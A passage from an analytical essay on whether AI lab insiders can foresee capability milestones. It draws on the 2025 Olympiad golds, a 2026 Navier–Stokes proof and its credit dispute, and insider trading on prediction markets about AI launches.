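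The colleague's estimate may also have been reasonable. Gold required full marks on five problems, so losing a single point would have meant silver. Wei says the model would have struggled with some sets of questions and done very well on others. An event with a 30% probability happens fairly often, and one gold medal can't show that the probability was higher.

### The other gold medal, and what public models could already do

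Google DeepMind announced two days later that its experimental model had solved the same five problems. The Olympiad's official graders had marked the proofs, and the company said it had waited to announce at the organisers' request. Google DeepMind had trained its model differently, with a collection of high-quality solutions and some general hints about Olympiad problems. An OpenAI employee who knew about Wei's project would have been wrong to assume that no other lab could match it.

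Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) suggests that the two labs succeeded at the same time because existing models were already close and the 2025 problems happened to suit them. Another possible explanation is that each lab had made a private breakthrough. Epoch AI uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, which ran from 5 to 50 that year. The models solved the five problems rated 25 or less and failed the one rated 50. Since 2000, only one other Olympiad had included five problems rated 25 or less.

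The Olympiad has two hard problems in a typical year. A model that solved only the other four would have earned 28 points and perhaps some partial credit. Google had scored 28 in 2024 and missed gold by one point.

Public evidence from before the contest also pointed towards success. In May 2025 Google announced that a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved a problem from the American olympiad rated 30, harder than any of the five. Epoch AI wrote that spring that existing models seemed to need only minor improvements to solve such problems. After the contest, testers gave the new problems to models that were already public. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with four attempts at each, solved the one rated 25 and earned substantial partial credit on two others. A professor at the University of California, Los Angeles reported getting the full gold-medal score from the same model by organising its work differently,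 without further training.

If that last result is right, the secrecy of OpenAI's technique mattered little for this milestone, because an outsider could have reached it with a public model and enough effort. But the result came after the contest, when people knew gold was possible. None of the public models the testers tried had solved the first problem, which most contestants found the easiest. Epoch AI also accepts that both labs had made progress in reliability. The labs' models could submit only one answer to each problem, and all five proofs were free of logical gaps.

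Brown had seen a new training technique and was excited about what it might do later, while Epoch AI was asking what the score showed about current ability. Forecasters who wanted to know whether AI would win gold in 2025 already had much of the evidence they needed, but they could not see how well Wei's technique worked.

### "Very far away"

In the same interview, the host asked whether AI might be solving Millennium Prize problems a year later, and Wei said they were "still very far away". He explained that a grade-school problem takes a person a couple of seconds and an Olympiad problem about an hour and a half. Research problems might take about 1,500 hours, and Millennium problems had occupied whole fields for people's lifetimes. He estimated the remaining gap at tens or hundreds of thousands of hours of human thought.

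By Wei's own numbers, AI had gone from problems that take two seconds to ones that take an hour and a half, a factor of 2,700, in about two years. At the same pace, it would reach 10,000-hour problems in late 2027 and 100,000-hour problems in mid-2028. OpenAI's proof for Navier–Stokes came in September 2026, earlier than even this trend would suggest. Few people had better access to private evidence about AI and mathematics than Wei did in the summer of 2025. But he could not have learned the date of the proof from OpenAI's secrets, because the model that produced it was still more than a year from starting its training.

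### Abilities that nobody had looked for

Before September 2026, OpenAI had twice found that its models could do much more mathematics than people had supposed. In January the mathematician Daniel Litt, who follows AI closely, had judged that current models were at about the level of contest problems. On 20 May OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a counterexample to a famous conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* says the announcement shook the mathematical world. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, the counterexample turned up during the company's usual evaluations, so OpenAI apparently learned what its model could do not long before everyone else.

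After OpenAI published the ten results around the start of August, Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician, gave the same problems to Claude Fable, his company's publicly available model. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes Alpöge's report that Fable had solved five of them within 24 hours. He used a generic prompt, gave the model no internet access, and took precautions to keep OpenAI's solutions from reaching it.

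Fable had been available since June. Any subscriber might have found those five proofs before OpenAI announced its own, and Anthropic's staff could have found them even earlier, but they had no reason to try those particular problems. Alpöge had the advantage of knowing that an AI model could solve each one, and someone who picked famous open problems at random would have failed more often. Still, a product on sale from OpenAI's main competitor could already do half of what had seemed to be an OpenAI secret.

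Brown said at the time that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success, and that it had solved no Millennium Prize problems "(yet)". He added that the company hadn't spent much on each problem and could use far more computing power.

### From the rumour to the proof

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, the New York University professor, were meanwhile working on equations closely related to Navier–Stokes. The two projects overlapped for less than a month.

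| Date in 2026 | Alpöge and Buckmaster | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Find a proof that fluid motion can break down under the Euler equations | |
| 22 August | Check the proof in Lean, a language that lets computers verify proofs | |
| 28 August | | Begins training a new internal model |
| 1 September | | Hears that two Millennium problems have solutions and sets the model to work on all the open ones |
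| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumours | |
| 5 September | | Has a proof for Navier–Stokes |
| 6 September | Buckmaster speaks to OpenAI researchers by phone | Finishes its Lean check and contacts the pair |
| 7 September | Publish their results just before midnight | |
| 8 September | | Publishes its proof |

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI had two reasons for starting when it did. Its new model was doing much better than its predecessors on the company's benchmarks. Sam Altman also wrote that the company had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem: "We were curious if ours could do it too."

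The Millennium problem has four official versions. A and B say that fluid motion always stays smooth, while C and D say that it can break down, with a smooth outside force allowed to act on the fluid. OpenAI says it then gave the different versions to separate groups of AI agents, which could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. It also gave them some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. By OpenAI's account, nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours, which surprised its researchers.

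The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. They switched to a further-trained version of the model when it became available, and passed the most useful ideas from one group to another. The proof of versions C and D came about 88 hours after the first agents had started. The successful group had around 10,000 agents running at once, and OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars. If all of them had run for the whole 88 hours, the total would have been 880,000 agent-hours. An hour of an agent's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's, but this total helps explain how the company closed a gap that Wei had measured in hundreds of thousands of hours of thought.

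On 31 August, OpenAI's staff could have told a forecaster that they had an unusually strong new model and hadn't yet tried it on the Millennium problems, but not that they were about to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. This information would have justified a much higher probability than outsiders gave, but not a confident forecast. OpenAI's researchers didn't know which of the problems they would solve until the Euler result came in.

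### What the rumour got wrong

In early September Andrew Curran, who writes about AI online, predicted that Anthropic would announce that Claude had solved Navier–Stokes. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), a compilation of public posts, says that 3.4 million people viewed the prediction over a weekend and that Curran had no independent information. (A view count can include the same person more than once, so the true number of readers was probably lower.)

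Elliot Glazer, who leads mathematics at Epoch AI, tried to find out where the story came from. He first heard, third-hand from an OpenAI employee, that Anthropic had solved one Millennium problem. A friend at OpenAI then told him it had solved two, but later said the source had garbled the story. Nobody repeating the story at OpenAI could trace it to anyone outside the company. Glazer eventually heard that in the original version, Claude had proved both Navier–Stokes and the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, true.

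| | The rumour | What the pair had |
|---|---|---|
| Who had done it | Anthropic, or Claude | Buckmaster and Alpöge in a personal collaboration, with help from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models |
| Millennium problems solved | Two, or one | None |
| Equations | Navier–Stokes | Euler and two related sets of equations |
| Conclusion | Fluid motion stays smooth | Fluid motion can break down |
| State of the work | With expert reviewers | Computer-checked, but barely readable |

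The pair also believed they had proved an easier version of Navier–Stokes, but they hadn't finished checking the proof. So the rumour was wrong about nearly everything except that someone connected with Anthropic had used AI to make a major advance on fluid equations.

After finishing its own proof, OpenAI still believed that the pair had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The company says it approached them on 6 September expecting to arrange a joint announcement of two solutions. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the discussions for OpenAI, says he was surprised to learn on the call that they had solved only the Euler problem (TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*). He and his colleagues had spent millions of dollars partly because they thought a competitor had already shown that AI could solve such problems. AI did turn out to be capable of this, but no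 competitor had shown it.

Glazer heard several versions of the rumour from different people, but the ones he could trace came from the same company, and he was right to become more doubtful as the details kept changing. A forecaster who followed his reasoning would have concluded that no lab had solved a Millennium problem. That was correct about Anthropic, but OpenAI had its proof by the weekend.

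### Where the accounts conflict

Buckmaster and OpenAI agree that OpenAI started its main effort after hearing about the pair's work, but disagree about whether it had heard more than a vague rumour.

Buckmaster was suspicious because OpenAI had used the approach he and Alpöge had quietly chosen, applying a smooth force to the fluid. He says that almost nobody else he knew of was working on it, and that a model wouldn't arrive at it within days from the problem statement alone. OpenAI replies that it had covered all four official versions of the problem and that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before publication. In Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (2026), Bubeck says the company's model solved the Euler problem by totally different means, but acknowledges that its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar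 to the pair's.

A public source could explain the similarity. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that both sides relied heavily on work by the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Their method layers infinitely many well-behaved solutions to build one that breaks down. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the force they needed was not smooth, and making it smooth was the main remaining obstacle. OpenAI's agents could read published mathematics, so they could have found this route without any leak. Alpöge's first impression was that OpenAI's proof looked more like another Euler proof of the pair's than the one they had published.

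Buckmaster also worried about Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, into which the pair had put drafts throughout the project. OpenAI says nobody accessed their data to solve the problem, but it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. If that happened, private knowledge passed from an Anthropic employee to OpenAI without anyone at OpenAI knowing.

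Bubeck and Buckmaster disagree less about how much humans helped than the exchange suggests. Bubeck told Alpöge that the model had produced the proof "with very little human input". Buckmaster objects that a whole team had worked on it and tried several approaches. OpenAI's description supports him, since its researchers chose the easier problems, moved the agents and passed ideas between groups. Bubeck says the team couldn't contribute much to the mathematics because nobody on it had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics. Both accounts can be true, and forecasters should note that an "autonomous" result may have depended on good management.

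The angriest dispute is over credit. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author because Alpöge works for Anthropic. Bubeck denies asking to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work, and says he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. Bubeck apologised for asking Buckmaster why he would ruin his career by going public. Nobody has independently tested either account of the calls. The question about data matters most for how private knowledge moves between labs, and TNW suggests that the agents' logs and details of the pair's Codex plans would help settle it.

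### How much secrecy mattered

The secrets in this case lasted much less than the two and a half months that Shlegeris estimates for the insider lead. Alpöge and Buckmaster kept their Euler proof private for 23 days. OpenAI had been training its new model for 11 days when it disclosed the model's existence, and it kept the finished proof private for three days.

Secrecy nevertheless left each lab with half the relevant evidence. Alpöge knew that AI could help solve the Euler problem with a smooth force. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, thought this could probably lead to a solution to Navier–Stokes. OpenAI knew it had a much more capable model. Anyone who knew both facts in late August would have had good reason to expect a solution soon. But Alpöge couldn't see OpenAI's model, and OpenAI had only a garbled account of his proof.

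Alpöge's colleagues may have known no more about the proof than OpenAI did. Buckmaster says the work was a personal project without official involvement from either man's employer. Bubeck disputes how separate it was, saying the pair admitted using internal Anthropic models. Either way, nothing indicates that most Anthropic employees knew about the proof. It could have been kept secret from them within their own company, whereas OpenAI's new model was a rival's secret.

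Córdoba, whose published method made the solution possible, told Scientific American that he and Martínez-Zoroa were "a little bit in shock". He knew the mathematics as well as anyone, but didn't know what the newest AI models could do with it. Tao came closer to anticipating the result, without inside information. On 3 September, two days before OpenAI had its proof, he used Navier–Stokes as his example of how an AI solution could harm a field. When readers connected his example with the rumours, he said he knew of no significant developments. He called the scenario hypothetical but "not completely implausible" given what AI could already do.

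The survey respondents who put such a result decades away were therefore missing public evidence as well as private information. By late August 2026, the public evidence included a promising method with one main obstacle left, ten recent AI results on other hard problems, and Brown's "(yet)". This wasn't enough to predict when the result would come, but it made a date in the 2050s very hard to defend.

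### The October results

On 6 October OpenAI published the 722 manuscripts from the same internal model. This was less surprising than the Navier–Stokes proof, because the company had already disclosed the model and said in September that it had solved more than 100 open problems. The number and importance of the results still startled mathematicians.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fully solved 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, and special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%. Within four days the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for difficult mathematics. The solved problems included 90 from a list of the 500 most important open problems, although AI systems had compiled that list.

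These results were also much cheaper than the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by the most expensive version of ChatGPT. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that at $100 to $1,000. One of the most important results, on the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are spaced, did not come from the standard procedure and probably took far more computing power.

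OpenAI's staff privately knew the model's success rate, but the rate depended heavily on which problems they chose. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. At that rate, the model would have solved 1,800 of the roughly 4,000 problems in the October release, almost five times the actual number. The earlier problems may have been easier, or the company may have spent more on each.

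Even someone who knew the overall success rate in advance could not have said which problems the model would solve. OpenAI's staff had to run the model to find out. Suppose a researcher had given each of the 4,000 problems a 9.3% chance. If 372 of them then yielded results, the Brier score would be 0.093 × 0.907 = 0.084. That score looks excellent even though the forecasts would not have separated likely successes from unlikely ones.

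### What famous surprises leave out

ChatGPT, DeepSeek, the Olympiad and Navier–Stokes became well-known cases partly because they surprised people who were well placed to predict them, so we can't use them to estimate how often insiders are surprised. If lab staff correctly predicted 95 of the next 100 major results, the five they missed would make good stories, and few people would remember the other 95. Journalists might tell the same five stories if the staff had predicted only 50.

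The stories also come mostly from people whose projects succeeded. Brown described his colleague's doubts in an interview about winning gold. Other researchers at OpenAI presumably had promising techniques that failed, as sceptical colleagues had predicted, and had no reason to discuss them on a podcast. Including those cases could make the colleague who turned down Brown's bet look like a sensible forecaster who was unlucky once.

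The October release was almost a fairer test, because OpenAI counted the failures as well as the successes. But OpenAI has not published any forecasts its researchers made for the 4,000 problems before the model tried them. With a probability for each problem, anyone could calculate how well the researchers could predict their own model's results.

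## Prediction markets and trading on inside knowledge

OpenAI hasn't published its researchers' forecasts of their own model's results, but some people inside technology companies appear to have bet on their forecasts in prediction markets. People in these markets trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 49 cents corresponds to a forecast of roughly 49%.

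In the three-lab example, each lab has a 20% chance of having secretly reached a milestone, so a contract that pays $1 if any of them has should cost about 49 cents. An employee of a lab that has succeeded gains by buying at any price below $1. Those purchases raise the price, which tells outsiders that some lab has probably succeeded. Averaging the three insiders' forecasts gave only 57%, but in a market the insider who knows the answer can keep buying after the price passes 57 cents.

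A market could also reveal that every lab has failed. Each insider, knowing only that their own lab had failed, would value the contract at 36 cents and sell at any higher price. If the price fell to 36 cents and nobody was buying, they could each infer that the other labs had failed, because an employee of a successful lab would have bought. The price should then fall towards zero.

### Why prices can't reveal everything

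In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed that prices can't reflect all available information when that information costs money to gather. If they did, nobody could earn back the cost of research by trading on it, so people would stop doing research and prices would no longer reflect what it finds. *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) applies this argument to prediction markets, where some mispricing has to remain to reward informed traders.

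Lab employees get inside information free through their work, but trading on it puts their jobs at risk. If an employee values the job at $1 million and sees a 2% chance of losing it over a bet, the expected cost of betting is $20,000. When the contract's price is 90 cents, a certain win earns 10 cents per contract, so the employee would have to buy more than 200,000 contracts to come out ahead. Nobody will sell that many in a small market, so the price can stay at 90 cents even when someone knows that the event is certain.

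Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey found another limit in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982). Rational traders who start with the same beliefs won't trade if private information is their only reason to do so. A trader offered 49 cents for a contract would suspect that the buyer knows it is worth more, and would refuse to sell.

A dealer who quotes prices to everyone faces a milder version of the same problem. Suppose an event is 50% likely, a tenth of the traders know the outcome, and the rest buy or sell at random. An order to buy raises the probability of the event to 55%, and an order to sell lowers it to 45%. To break even, the dealer has to sell at 55 cents and buy at 45. If half the traders know the outcome, the prices are 75 and 25 cents. If they all know it, the dealer charges $1 and pays nothing, and trading stops.

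Markets therefore need people who trade for other reasons, such as fun or overconfidence. A sponsor can also pay to make up for a shortage of such traders. Nechepurenko describes a method by the economist Robin Hanson in which an automated dealer always offers a price and the sponsor's loss is capped. When such a market opens at 50%, one informed trader can win at most the sponsor's maximum loss. To offer the employee in the example a $20,000 profit, the sponsor would have to risk $20,000 on every question.

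### Bets on OpenAI's products

In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee over trades on prediction markets. According to the extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff that this person had used confidential company information on outside markets such as Polymarket. OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades. (The company's dismissal of three safety researchers that October was a separate matter.)

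Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, which identifies traders by their cryptocurrency wallet addresses. The data firm Unusual Whales searched those records for bets on OpenAI events since March 2023 and flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades. Many concerned release dates, including those of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora, and others concerned Sam Altman's job. Two days after OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return, made more than $16,000 and never used the wallet to trade again.

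The largest cluster came in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. Thirteen wallets with no trading history staked a total of $309,486 on the right outcome, or about $24,000 each on average.

The sums involved in bets on GPT-5.2 were much smaller. The Information reported that in the week before the release, a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December 2025. The model came out on 11 December, and four of the accounts made just over $13,000 combined, which is very little for anyone who risked a job at a frontier lab to earn it.

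The most detailed allegations concern Google's search rankings. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that the software engineer Michele Spagnuolo risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. According to the complaint, as reported by Fortune (2026), he bet that the singer d4vd would be Google's most-searched person of the year when the market probability was near zero.

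The FBI says that Spagnuolo had "elevated access", but OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026) reports that, according to a Google spokesperson, he used a tool available to all employees. If Google is right, many employees could have looked up data that contradicted the market, yet the price was still badly wrong. Most of them presumably didn't know about the market, didn't care, or obeyed the company's rules. A price near zero is therefore poor evidence that nobody inside a company has information that contradicts it.

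### Why a flag doesn't prove inside knowledge

Unusual Whales looked at several factors, including each account's age, trading history and bet size. A new wallet that makes one large winning bet and then disappears looks suspicious, but lucky traders can produce the same pattern. Suppose 10,000 people without inside information each open an account and make one large bet at 10 cents. If the prices are fair, about 1,000 of them will win, and some will take the money and leave. If 50 insiders do the same and all win, a search for new accounts with one big win could find about 1,050 people, fewer than 5% of them insiders.

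The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit, searched all of Polymarket in this way. According to Inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026), the group looked for accounts that opened, won a bet of at least $2,500 at odds of 35% or less, and often then cashed out and vanished. It found 556, of which 152 did especially well in military markets, with earnings of $8 million and a win rate of 97.2%. A high win rate was to be expected because the search selected accounts that had won. David Szakonyi, a co-founder of the group, also warned that big traders and bots can see unusual bets on Polymarket and often copy them.

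Copying could also explain some of the bets on the browser launch. Thirteen independent newcomers would be unlikely to make the same correct bet by luck, but one person could have opened all 13 wallets, or one person could have bet first and others followed. Some might have read a press report or noticed a change on OpenAI's website. A list of suspicious wins would also leave out any cluster of new wallets that bet on the wrong date.

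Academic screens are more careful. Nechepurenko describes one by Mitts and Ofir, who scored more than 210,000 wallet-market pairs on bet size relative to other people's bets, bet size relative to the trader's usual bets, profit, how soon before the event the bet came, and whether the trader bet consistently in one direction. The flagged trades won 69.9% of the time, far more often than chance would produce, and Mitts and Ofir estimate the unusual profits at $143 million over two years. Their screen also favours winners, because profit is part of the score. It can show that a group of trades is very unusual, but not which traders had inside information.

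Prices alone are even less help in detecting inside trading. Nechepurenko proposes a leakage score, the share of a contract's total price movement that happens before the news. If a contract opens at 20 cents, reaches 60 cents just before the announcement and pays out $1, the score is 40/80, or 50%. In a trial on 725 markets, using an estimated time for the news, the score did not distinguish them from a comparison group. Prices can also rise before an announcement because outsiders have reasoned well from public evidence.

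Skilled outsiders probably far outnumber insiders. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) cites a study by Gómez-Cram and colleagues of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts. The study attributes most of the movement of prices towards the right answer to about 54,000 accounts (3.14%). Only 1,950 accounts were candidates for trading on non-public information.

The OpenAI dismissal is stronger evidence than any of these screens because the company investigated a known person. It confirms that at least one employee traded on confidential information, but nobody has publicly linked that employee to any of the 60 flagged wallets.

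### What the prices tell a forecaster

The suspicious bets on OpenAI's products were made days before the launches, while Shlegeris estimates the insider lead at two and a half months. So even if insiders made every flagged trade, outsiders could have learned what staff knew from these markets only a few days before the launches.

They also revealed more about dates than about abilities. A surge of bets on a launch by Saturday suggests that the product exists and that the company is nearly ready, but it gives outsiders almost no information about how good the product is. Nechepurenko lists eight publicly documented cases of suspected insider trading on Polymarket, and seven were on contracts of the form "Will X happen by date Y?"

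Such contracts combine two questions, whether something will happen and when, which *Whether Is Not When* (2026) tries to separate in Polymarket's prices. This is easier when the same event has contracts with several deadlines. Suppose contracts on a new model cost 30 cents for release by 13 December, 70 cents by 31 December and 95 cents by the end of March. Subtracting gives a 40% chance of release in the second half of December, and a 5% chance that it comes after March or never. A trader who knows only that the launch will slip by a week would sell the first contract and leave the others alone. Someone who saw only the first price fall might think the project had failed.

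Bets on secret capabilities are harder to settle. A contract needs a public outcome before its deadline, and an employee who knows a model is excellent may not know when the company will release it. Contracts on which company will top a public ranking at the end of a month depend more directly on capability, but an insider trading them also has to guess what rivals are about to release.

The Navier–Stokes episode suggests how little warning a market might give. OpenAI had its proof for three days before publishing it, so its staff could have given traders at most three days' notice of a finished result. The false rumour that Anthropic had solved the problem was already circulating, and it would also have raised the price of any contract on a Millennium solution. Traders who believed it would have bet correctly on a solution but been wrong about its source, and nobody could have told from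 the price which lab had the proof.

Researchers have measured the accuracy of prediction markets most thoroughly in politics. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that Polymarket and Kalshi both had better Brier scores in the national presidential race than every poll-based model. Kalshi also beat all of these models in the state and Senate races. But on control of the House of Representatives, someone who used the FiveThirtyEight model to bet against the markets would have made 32 cents per dollar on Kalshi and 40 on Polymarket. Kalshi's markets on individual House districts ran for only six days, and their low trading volume made them less accurate.

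Contracts on AI launches may share that weakness, since many are short-lived and some are small. They also differ from election contracts because someone knows the planned launch date in advance, whereas nobody knows an election result. A platform's overall record is therefore a weak guide to the accuracy of its AI markets. A fair test would compare the Brier scores of market prices with those of forecasts from a site where nobody bets money, at fixed times before each deadline, such as 60 days, a week and a day. If insiders are the main source of accuracy, the market's advantage should appear mostly in the last week.

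### The dispute over insider trading

Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, has defended informed trading as the purpose of the market. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* quotes him saying that Polymarket "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market". His point follows from the three-lab example, where the price can reach the right answer only if the employee who knows it trades. The argument isn't wrong just because Polymarket benefits from the trading.

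Employers object that the information belongs to them. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) explains that Google allegedly kept its search rankings secret until their release because early disclosure could have reduced media interest, advertising revenue and the value of a coordinated launch. An AI lab has similar reasons to keep a release date secret, and a rival that watches the market can move its own launch earlier.

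Insiders' profits also come from the people they trade with, who may demand better prices or leave, as the dealer example shows. If a ban reduced the share of traders who know the outcome from 10% to 2%, the gap between the dealer's buying and selling prices would shrink from ten cents to two. More outsiders might then find it worth doing careful research. A ban could therefore make prices more accurate for questions that public evidence can answer, such as whether a benchmark trend will continue, but it would almost certainly make them less accurate for a launch date known to a few dozen people.

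The most important objection for AI safety is that staff can influence the outcomes they bet on. An engineer who has bet against a release by Friday can delay it by investigating another bug, while one who has bet on the release gains from rushing the safety tests. Even employees who can't affect the outcome have a reason to keep information secret while they are buying, because the price rises as soon as others find out. The incentive to reveal information may therefore take effect only at the last moment, when forecasters have little use for it.

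### Platform rules and US law in late 2026

The two large platforms, Kalshi and Polymarket, now present themselves as opponents of insider trading. Kalshi announced in February 2026 that it had banned two people for insider trading, one of them a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast. By June it was requiring traders in some sensitive markets to disclose their work background and had set up a whistleblower channel, according to 商傳媒's *Google工程師靠內部數據狂賺120萬美元 預測市場爆發內線交易危機* (2026). Its chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that transparent trading helps to expose insiders (Stephanie, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*, 2026). Polymarket said in May that it was the only platform whose cooperation had led to insider trading charges in the United States. The Information reported that more employers were also extending their bans on trading stocks with confidential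 information to cover prediction markets.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) is the main federal regulator of prediction markets. In a request for comment that March, the CFTC (2026) described them as "information aggregation vehicles" and included a group of questions about inside information. Prosecutors brought criminal cases before the CFTC had settled those questions. On 23 April they announced the first federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market (*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, 2026). They accuse Gannon Van Dyke, an American soldier, of using classified information about the operation against Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, to make $409,881 in 13 trades. The charges against Spagnuolo came a month later.

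Both cases raise the question of whether these bets are swaps, financial contracts that the CFTC oversees. Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss his case. They argue that the prosecutors' definition of a swap would make a charity raffle a financial instrument, that American law doesn't reach an Italian in Zurich who bets on a foreign platform, and that the information had no commercial value to Google (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026, quoting Wired). A legal expert told Wired that the swaps question will probably go to the Supreme Court. It remains open for Van Dyke's trial, which was about to begin in New York in early December (Tupikova, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*, 2026).

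Neither case concerns an AI launch, but a ruling on swaps would probably apply to bets on launches too. Until there is a ruling, lab employees can't be sure whether such a bet is a federal crime, though OpenAI's employees know they can be fired for it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the stock market, is also watching prediction markets for insider trading, as Stephanie reports in *SEC eyes enforcement action over prediction market insider trading* (2026).

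Anonymous betting will soon become harder on regulated exchanges. On 23 November the CFTC announced a final rule on the data they must report about certain event contracts (Crowdfund Insider, *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). The new system starts on 29 January 2027 and requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026). That should make it easier to check whether someone who won a bet on an OpenAI launch works at OpenAI. The rule may have little effect on Polymarket's main platform, which is run by a Panama-based entity and barred by the United States from serving Americans. Lab staff who still want to bet on inside knowledge will have more reason to use that platform, where outsiders see only a wallet address.
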